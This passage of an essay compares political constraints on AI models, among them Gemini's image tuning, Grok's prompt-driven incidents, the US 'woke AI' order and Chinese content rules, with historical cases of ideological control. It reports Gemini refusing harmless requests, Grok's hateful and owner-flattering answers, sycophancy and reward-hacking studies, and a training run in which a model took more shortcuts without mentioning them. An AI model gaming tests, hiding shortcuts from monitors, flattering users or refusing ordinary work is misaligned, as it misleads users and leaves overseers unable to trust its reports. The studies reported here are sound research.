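American companies have also put political constraints into their models, from opposite political directions. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages after xAI told it not to worry about offending the politically correct. Both companies publicly explained what had gone wrong, which DeepSeek has not done for R1's code. Their explanations help show where each constraint was introduced, although both companies had an interest in defending their products.

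### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, and within weeks users were sharing plainly false results. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) mentions the soldiers and non-white versions of America's Founding Fathers.

Google's senior vice president Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, attributed the image generator's errors to two faults. First, Google had tuned the feature to vary people's ethnicity, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players probably don't want them all to be the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where the historical context or the user's wording determined who should appear. Second, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests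 that it treated as sensitive.

It is debatable whether the original rule was ideological. Varying the ethnicity of an imaginary dog walker contradicts no historical evidence. The rule produced falsehoods only when the feature applied it to real groups. Similarly, Xie and colleagues found that a model trained only on harmful requests went on to refuse many harmless ones.

The errors in the false pictures were close to the contested topic, since both the tuning and the errors concerned the race of the people shown. Drawing a suspension bridge, for example, would have been a task far from that topic. Gemini may also have refused prompts further from the topic, because Raghavan calls some of the refused prompts "very anodyne", but he gives no examples.

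He also doesn't specify whether Google did the tuning by training the model further, adding hidden instructions to users' requests, or both. He writes that the app was separate from Google's underlying AI models and that its pictures came from another model, Imagen 2. If so, the picture tuning had no obvious way to affect Gemini's programming or mathematics.

Google first stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people and promised extensive testing before it resumed. This was a much broader step than deleting an instruction, which suggests that Google had no quick fix, though it may only have been cautious after an embarrassing month.

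### A question about a baseball player

Grok answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user who wanted to confirm baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got an explanation of the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song.

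Looking up a salary has nothing to do with South African politics, so this was a failure on a distant task, and a much more obvious one than R1's insecure code. The behaviour stopped within hours, and xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's standing instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The weights had not changed, so Grok could presumably still look up a salary, but users could not depend on it to do so during those hours.

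xAI did not disclose the wording of the instruction, so it is unclear how much this incident reveals about spillover. The irrelevant answer to a baseball question was an unintended side effect if the instruction covered only questions about South Africa, but it was ordered if the instruction told Grok to raise the subject everywhere. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok gave users the second version, saying it had been instructed to accept the genocide narrative as real and reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". But chatbots often invent such details, and Grok's answer to the baseball fan had called the claim "highly debated", which fits poorly with an order to treat it as fact.

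xAI promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on who could change the instructions. It also began publishing them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online.

### The instructions xAI blamed in July

By early July xAI was deliberately changing Grok's political instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

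xAI apologized and blamed neither of these published instructions. It attributed the posts to an update that had accidentally brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. The fault, it wrote in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), was "independent of the underlying language model".

To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and observed what changed. It identified three passages, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these passages led Grok to reinforce any hatred already in a thread and to set aside its "core values" in order to engage users.

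Only one of the three passages is political. The other two would be ordinary in a customer-service bot, but without them the political passage might have produced rudeness instead of praise for Hitler. xAI did not publish separate results for each passage, so the incident is poor evidence of what a political instruction does on its own. The political passage is also an unusual constraint, because it allowed Grok to offend people but did not tell it what view to take.

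Some outsiders doubted that the instructions were the whole explanation. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly released its next model, Grok 4. She thought properly fixing the problem would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. xAI's experiments only partly resolve this doubt. If the posts stop when a line is removed, they depended on that line, but the same line might have done much less harm in a model with different training.

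The promise to publish the instructions did not help outsiders check any of this. Willison looked for the line about offending people in the history of Grok's published instructions and did not find it. xAI was updating that record by hand, so readers could not tell which instructions Grok was following.

Instructions also had a limited effect on Grok's opinions. *The New York Times* asked Grok political questions under successive versions of its instructions, and The Decoder summarizes the results in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Fine-tuning had a broader effect on GPT-4.1 in Graham and colleagues' experiments, although the two tests are too different to compare closely.

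### Searching for Musk's opinion

Soon after Grok 4 came out on July 9, users noticed that it looked up the views of its owner, Elon Musk, when answering controversial questions. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its written reasoning. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when a user asked for the best type of mango.

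The instructions did not tell Grok 4 to do this; they asked for sources representing all sides of contentious subjects. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it should align itself with xAI because the company built it. Grok 4 behaved much like one of Prendergast's yes-men, although no one has shown that its training rewarded agreement with Musk. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it gave a longer answer with a range of sources.

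xAI first added a note to the published instructions admitting that this was not the right policy for a "truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". By July 15 it had also told Grok that "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, as Willison (2025) relates. A further line dealt with users who asked for Grok's surname. Having none, it had searched the web, found a joke about July 8 and answered "MechaHitler". The new line told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

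xAI made these additions in days, but its own note implies that the tendency lay at least partly in the weights, and an instruction can suppress such a tendency without removing it. The mango question suggests that the tendency was confined to contested topics, though it is a single example.

In November Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. It ranked him above LeBron James for fitness and Albert Einstein for intelligence, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with leading questions, and many of the posts disappeared. Leading questions can draw flattery out of a chatbot, but asking the same questions about another billionaire would show whether Grok flattered everyone or favoured its owner.

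Uren found the episode funny but wondered whether Grok could be trusted on anything that went against Musk's interests. That doubt would cover some fairly technical work, such as comparing the safety records of electric cars, but not obviously tasks like writing a sorting algorithm.

### Why test scores might miss it

Neither Raghavan's post nor the xAI explanations that Willison quotes compare programming or mathematics scores from before and after the faults. Even those scores might have missed an effect, because testers usually question a model directly, without the standing instructions of a bot that replies on X. A benchmark run on May 14 could have produced normal scores while the bot was bringing up South Africa in replies to baseball fans. To measure the effect of an instruction, a tester would have to ask the model the same technical questions with and without it.

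xAI's safety documents are not much help either. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and known risks. A later card acknowledged political bias and sycophancy but gave no meaningful detail about what xAI had done to reduce them. The card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

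### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

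The order rests on a version of the spillover claim. It calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", but all of its examples involve tasks close to race or gender rather than distant ones. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, another declined to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a third gave an answer opposing misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

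In December 2025, White House budget director Vought told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave them until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for a model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. In a footnote, Vought suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The office therefore expects political slant to matter less in at least some technical work.

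Turning the principles into contract terms proved difficult. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, published drafts that companies called vague. One industry coalition objected in its comments that a contractor reselling someone else's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

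The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come. It drops the ban on partisan judgements and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually and put accuracy first. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

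The order remains binding. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a Pentagon memo dated October 20 described compliance as mandatory and gave purchasing staff template contract language that they can adapt to each product.

### Lifting a constraint or imposing one

Supporters see the order as removing a constraint that developers had imposed. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump at the signing urging companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology". The Gemini pictures are the best evidence for this view, because Google admitted that they were inaccurate. The order also does not restrict what companies sell to private customers, and it lets them meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

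Critics see the order as a new state constraint. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicted that it would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) likened it to China's state-driven approach. In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label any content they dislike "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that an administration could still use the October clause to press vendors, but thought the shorter text left less room to do so.

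The truth-seeking principle ties answers to the evidence, so it is not in itself an ideological constraint, but the neutrality principle could become one. The order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" in its definition of DEI, and social scientists study both with data. A vendor afraid of losing a contract might train its model to avoid that research even where the results are solid. The two principles may also conflict, since the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained for truthfulness tended to lean left.

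So far the American rules are much looser than the Chinese ones. They don't set a quota of questions that a model must refuse or require an approved account of any event. A company could also satisfy an agency by changing the instructions in the government's version of a chatbot, without changing the model's weights.

If agencies enforce the rules unevenly and overlook bias that officials like, a federal contract becomes an unreliable sign that a model can be trusted. Hickok, whose organization had joined others in warning the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, complained in March 2026 that the administration was still expanding its use. Grok was available on a Pentagon platform for more than 3 million people.

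Hickok also objected that vendors were testing their own products. The October clause partly addresses this by letting the government run its own tests. It also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any significant change that makes a model's answers more biased, less truthful or worse in quality. An agency should therefore find out if making its model more neutral worsened the model's technical work, provided that the vendor measured both.

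## Which mechanisms carry over to AI, and where the comparison fails

The table lists the cases. Soviet biology and Soviet physics have separate rows, as do the American chatbots Gemini and Grok. The last column rates the evidence for the losses in each row.

| Case | Constraint | Distance of the damaged task | Capability lost | Dependability lost | Likely mechanism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
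| Soviet biology | Genes do not exist | Mostly near | Large, through teaching | Large: false yields, forced recantations | Loyalty selection, distorted feedback | Strong for biology, weak beyond it |
| Soviet physics | No "idealist" interpretations | Near | Little | Some: accusations replaced arguments | Self-censorship | Moderate, nothing measured |
| German mathematics | Dismissal for ancestry or politics | Far | Large among students | Not measured | Loss of good teachers | Strong, but not about doctrine |
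| Chinese harvests | The Great Leap is succeeding | Near; exports and planning further off | Little known | Very large | Distorted feedback | Strong for false reports, disputed for deaths |
| Refusal training | Refuse harmful requests | Far | None to 39 points, depending on method | Refusals of harmless requests | Unfamiliar, very short training answers | Strong |
| Training on falsehoods | Assert what the model represents as false | Far | Little | Over 60% misaligned answers in the worst case | Inferred character | Strong for the spread, weaker for the cause |
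| One-sided answers | Left or right slant | Other political topics, some further off | None on an easy test | Mixed | Inferred speaker | Moderate |
| Chinese models | State content rules | Near | Small at most | Large on contested topics | Learned policy | Weak on distant tasks |
| DeepSeek-R1's code | The same rules | Far | None shown | Refusals, perhaps insecure code | Bad associations with names | Fair for refusals, weak for code |
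| Gemini's pictures | Vary people's ethnicity | Near | None shown | False historical pictures | Rule applied too widely | Google's own account |
| Grok's replies | Political instructions | Far, for some hours | None shown | Irrelevant and hateful answers | Instructions read with every request | Mostly xAI's own account |

Two rows, German mathematics and refusal training, show a clear loss of capability far from the contested topic. German students lost good teachers, most of whom the government had dismissed for their ancestry, and the refusal-trained models lost accuracy mainly because of how their training examples were worded. The content of a doctrine did not cause either loss of capability. More rows show losses of dependability, but most of those losses are close to the contested topic.

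The cases are a biased sample. Lysenko is famous because he did so much damage, and CrowdStrike's result drew attention because it was alarming. Counting them would therefore exaggerate how often constraints cause harm.

### Withholding without fear

Loury's account of self-censorship depends on people wanting to remain in good standing and foreseeing how listeners will judge them. A language model has no career to protect, and training makes an output less likely when graders penalize it, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to fear. But the result can be the same in both cases, with knowledge staying intact while its expression changes.

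Most of the small Chinese models that Frank examined seemed to work this way. The exception was the Qwen3 model that replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, in which the policy and the facts were apparently entangled. Frank also found that a probe could pick out politically sensitive questions from the internal activity of Yi-1.5-9B, made by the Chinese company 01.AI, yet the model refused none of them in English and only about 6% in Chinese. Learning to recognize a forbidden subject therefore seems to be separate from learning to withhold an answer.

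The best evidence of what happens when training penalizes openness comes from a case unrelated to politics. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means scoring well without doing the task, such as by writing a program that recognizes the test and prints the expected answer. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used terms associated with cheating, fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

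Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions during the run. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

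Something similar happened to Chinese harvest reports after Mao purged Peng Dehuai. Shortages continued, but people stopped reporting them because bad news was punished. However, Google's run was small, contributed to no product and penalized talk of cheating rather than a political opinion. It doesn't show whether penalizing politically unwelcome reasoning would make a model less open about unrelated matters, such as a flaw in its code.

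A developer can avoid this damage by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, as Google says it does. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted in its reasoning that Falun Gong was a sensitive group before it declined to write the code, so a reader could see the probable cause of the refusal. If training had penalized such remarks, the reader might have seen only a refusal, or perhaps a poor program with no explanation.

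### Approval and automatic checks

Human raters who can't tell whether an answer is true may reward an AI for agreeing with them, much like the boss in Prendergast's model of yes-men. Agreeing with the user at the cost of truth is called sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

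*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when users stated a wrong opinion, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. It also describes work tracing this behaviour to late stages of processing, where the models overrode facts they had learned. This is similar to a county official knowing the size of the harvest but reporting a different figure. Greater ability may not help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring the user's views, not because they have learned less.

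Some of the agreement may be reasonable, though, because a model that was unsure of its answer has grounds to reconsider when a user objects. As the title of *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) suggests, a test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy will overstate the problem.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In a simplified version of their result, a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability *p*. Every answer that agrees earns *d* more reward than every answer that corrects the user. Training then changes the odds of agreement to

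new odds = *e*^(*βd*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *β* measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose raters choosing between the two kinds of answer prefer agreement 59% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, *e*^*d* is then 59/41, or about 1.44. A model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with 26% if *β* is 1 and 61% if *β* is 5. A model that was almost certain of the truth, and agreed only 0.1% of the time, would agree 0.6% of the time even with the stronger push. So a mild preference among raters can have a large effect, but mainly where the model was undecided to begin with.

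In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured people's preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human ratings. They counted how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers and subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose the answers | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user's moral claim was invalid |
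|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The 59% in the example is the HH-RLHF figure excluding ties. It includes many cases where the user was right and the model should agree, so the example probably overstates the pressure to endorse falsehoods. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not generally teach models to flatter. The preference for agreement depends heavily on who does the rating. As the stakes of the user's claim rose, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured agreement more strongly, while Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it less.

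Written grading rules can also add to the pressure. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automatic grader. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rules emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony than when they played those values down. This is the closest of their experiments to an ideological constraint, because training rewards a value that somebody wrote down. The effect was small even though they had searched for values likely to produce it, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

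The largest effect they measured in use came from placing a profile of the user directly before the question, which required no training and raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Hanson's advice that a boss should hide her opinion until the last moment would apply here too. However, an earlier conversation with a different user also increased agreement, so the models were not just tailoring answers to the person asking.

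A developer who knows about the bias can correct for it. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising during training, which leaves the rest of the training largely unchanged. Chinese harvest officials could not expect such a correction, because the people who could change the incentives wanted the large figures. A developer under state content rules might be in a similar position on contested topics, where the law requires the biased answer.

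Mathematics and programming are better protected because software can check the answers, and a failed check reveals an error as plainly as a bomb that does not explode. If such a checker rewarded wrong answers, Shapira and colleagues would attribute the fault to a badly specified check rather than to raters' preferences. A content rule about Tibet does not change whether a sorting algorithm works. This may be one reason Chinese models can program well while giving the official account of 1989.

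But a model can learn to cheat an automatic check. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks with tests that a model could pass by cheating. Both learned to cheat reliably and kept cheating on new tasks with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Learning to cheat did not make either model egregiously misaligned in general.

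The comparison with a bomb holds only as far as the tests cover what the user needs. A nuclear test measures almost exactly what a government wants from a nuclear weapon, but a software test measures only what its author thought to check. For example, the website that R1 built for Uyghurs worked but left its admin page open to anyone. Automatic checks should protect a model's capability well, but its dependability only where someone has written a check for it.

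### What scores and refusal counts still reveal

An engineering certificate loses value when examiners pass candidates for their loyalty. Benchmark scores mostly avoid this problem, because politics doesn't count towards a mathematics score and anyone with the published weights can repeat the test. A high score is still good evidence that a model can do tasks of that kind, provided the developer did not train on the questions, but it is poor evidence of how the model behaves when a prompt mentions something the benchmark leaves out.

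Approval by the Chinese regulator is closer to the corrupted certificate. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite reports that developers had to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 questions for their models to refuse, far more than the 300 in the later national standard. About half of the prepared questions concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. An outsider who knows only that a model passed can't tell how much of the result is due to obedience and how much to carefulness.

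A refusal shows that something stopped the model from answering, but a count of zero refusals, as with Alibaba's latest small models, shows very little. The wording of the refused questions is more informative than the count. Frank found that Chinese models could refuse even a plain question such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only when the question was provocative. An auditor can therefore vary the wording to distinguish a ban on a subject from caution about tone.

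As with Kimi K2, the result can also depend on how many questions the auditor asks. With eight questions each on Chinese and Western events, Baidu's ERNIE appeared to censor the Western events more, but with 32 each it censored the Chinese events far more.

Written reasoning is another sign of whether to trust a solution, and Google's figures suggest how much a penalty can weaken it. Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions involve a shortcut and that the reasoning for the rest never mentions one. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut has a 4.6% chance of involving one. If 36.4% go unmentioned, the chance is 13.5%, even though the reasoning looks equally clean.

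### Selecting people and selecting text

Germany lost mathematicians because the government dismissed them and they emigrated. That mechanism doesn't carry over to AI, because a model's algebra skills are stored in its weights, not in people who can leave or be killed. Training a model to follow a constraint can still damage those skills, but that is a technical fault that a better method may avoid, as the refusal experiments showed.

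The historical mechanism applies directly to AI laboratories, because they employ people. If a government chose AI researchers for their politics, Waldinger's results suggest that the harm would fall on those who learned from these researchers or might have joined them, and that it would take years to appear. China's draft rule on the political direction of internet staff is a step toward such selection, but nobody has measured how a rule like this affects research. Current benchmark scores might not reveal the loss, because the people who built today's models trained before it.

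Ball and Hackemann warn that a company could also steer a model by choosing sympathetic people to rate its answers and briefing them carefully. The table of ratings supports this somewhat, because different groups of raters differed in how they judged agreement with invalid moral claims, even though nobody had picked them for loyalty.

Some training methods remove the need to choose between ability and loyalty. In what Ball and Hackemann call guideline-based alignment, a model applies written principles in place of human ratings. Whoever controls the principles can rewrite them without hiring or firing anyone. The Soviet and German governments, by contrast, had to find scientists who were both able and politically acceptable, and they lost the skills of every able one they turned away. A company can keep its best engineers, whatever their private views, and write its political requirements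 into the principles. It still needs people willing to write and enforce those principles, and some of its engineers may object, but far fewer people have to be politically acceptable.

The people who write training text are the nearest equivalent of teachers. According to Ball and Hackemann, Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, in 2023. The *People's Daily*, which had printed reports of record harvests in 1958, was developing a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training AI. Selecting text can have a deep effect because a model can't report a fact missing from its training text unless later training or the user supplies it.

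Selecting text is also more precise than selecting teachers. When Soviet officials dismissed a geneticist, his students lost everything else he could teach them. A developer can drop an article about Tiananmen and keep every engineering textbook. Tice and colleagues filtered most discussion of AI out of their training data, and their models lost almost no general ability. The Chinese standard is less precise, since it can make a developer exclude a whole website because of some of its pages.

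### Where the comparison fails

A researcher can measure the effect of a constraint by training one copy of a model with it and another without it, but nobody can rerun Soviet history without Lysenko. This is the greatest advantage of the AI evidence, and a reason to prefer it to historical analogy wherever the two conflict.

In practice the advantage is smaller, because developers have published no such pair of full-size models, one with Chinese political training and one without. Researchers also detect only what they think to ask about, as Dubiński and colleagues did with their question about a fishing trip.

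A constraint on a model is also easier to reverse. xAI removed a faulty instruction within hours, whereas the man who had chaired the August 1948 session was still running the Soviet agricultural academy 14 years after Lysenko's protector lost power. According to Ball and Hackemann, hidden instructions are superficial and easy to change, later training takes more resources and persists, and filtering the original data is the hardest to do and goes deepest. A developer who has kept an earlier copy of the weights can return to it.

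Only whoever holds the earlier copy has that option, and a company under state rules may not be allowed to use it. Restoring facts that filtering removed may mean repeating the most expensive part of the training. Some effects also spread beyond the model. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models censor their answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text has passed through Chinese government control. Reversing one company's constraint would not remove text that other developers have already collected.

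In other respects a model is more exposed than a country. A doctrine about heredity reached a Soviet metallurgist only through lectures, which he could ignore, or through the possible loss of colleagues. A model uses the same weights for every subject, so a change of character learned from one subject can appear in all the others. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw this in the models they had trained on wrong answers. They compared the models' internal activity on 50 neutral questions with the patterns associated with eight traits. The activity had moved most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, whether the wrong answers had been about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport. It moved further the more wrong those answers were.

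This is the strongest reason to expect spillover in AI, even though history shows little of it. Yet the effects seem more contained in models that have received political training. Those that Frank tested gave the official line on Tiananmen and a neutral account of the Kent State shootings. One explanation is that the experiments used small training sets in which every example was wrong, while commercial developers mix political examples with a lot of ordinary material. Another is that the damage appears only in contexts that resemble the political training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues consider this kind of misalignment much harder to detect than the broad kind.

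People may be similar in this respect, if Alexander is right that a school that drills approved answers produces graduates who are incurious in every subject. But schooling works more slowly and less uniformly than fine-tuning. It takes years, and some students resist, while each fine-tuned model in these experiments learned its new behaviour from at most a few thousand examples.

Copies of a model are also more uniform than the people in an institution. Chinese statisticians could privately keep the true harvest figures, and Soviet physicists could set up genetics laboratories in their own institutes. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if political training introduces a flaw, all of them have it and there is no unaffected copy to compare them with.

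Users can consult a rival company's model in place of a dissenting colleague. Frank took the internal signal of political sensitivity from Qwen3 and removed it from the activity of Zhipu's GLM-4, which still refused four of 48 questions, compared with five before. The constraints evidently work differently inside the two models, so the models may fail on different questions, and comparing their answers could expose what either one leaves out. The check is weaker if both models learned from the same censored text, or if one trained on the other's answers.
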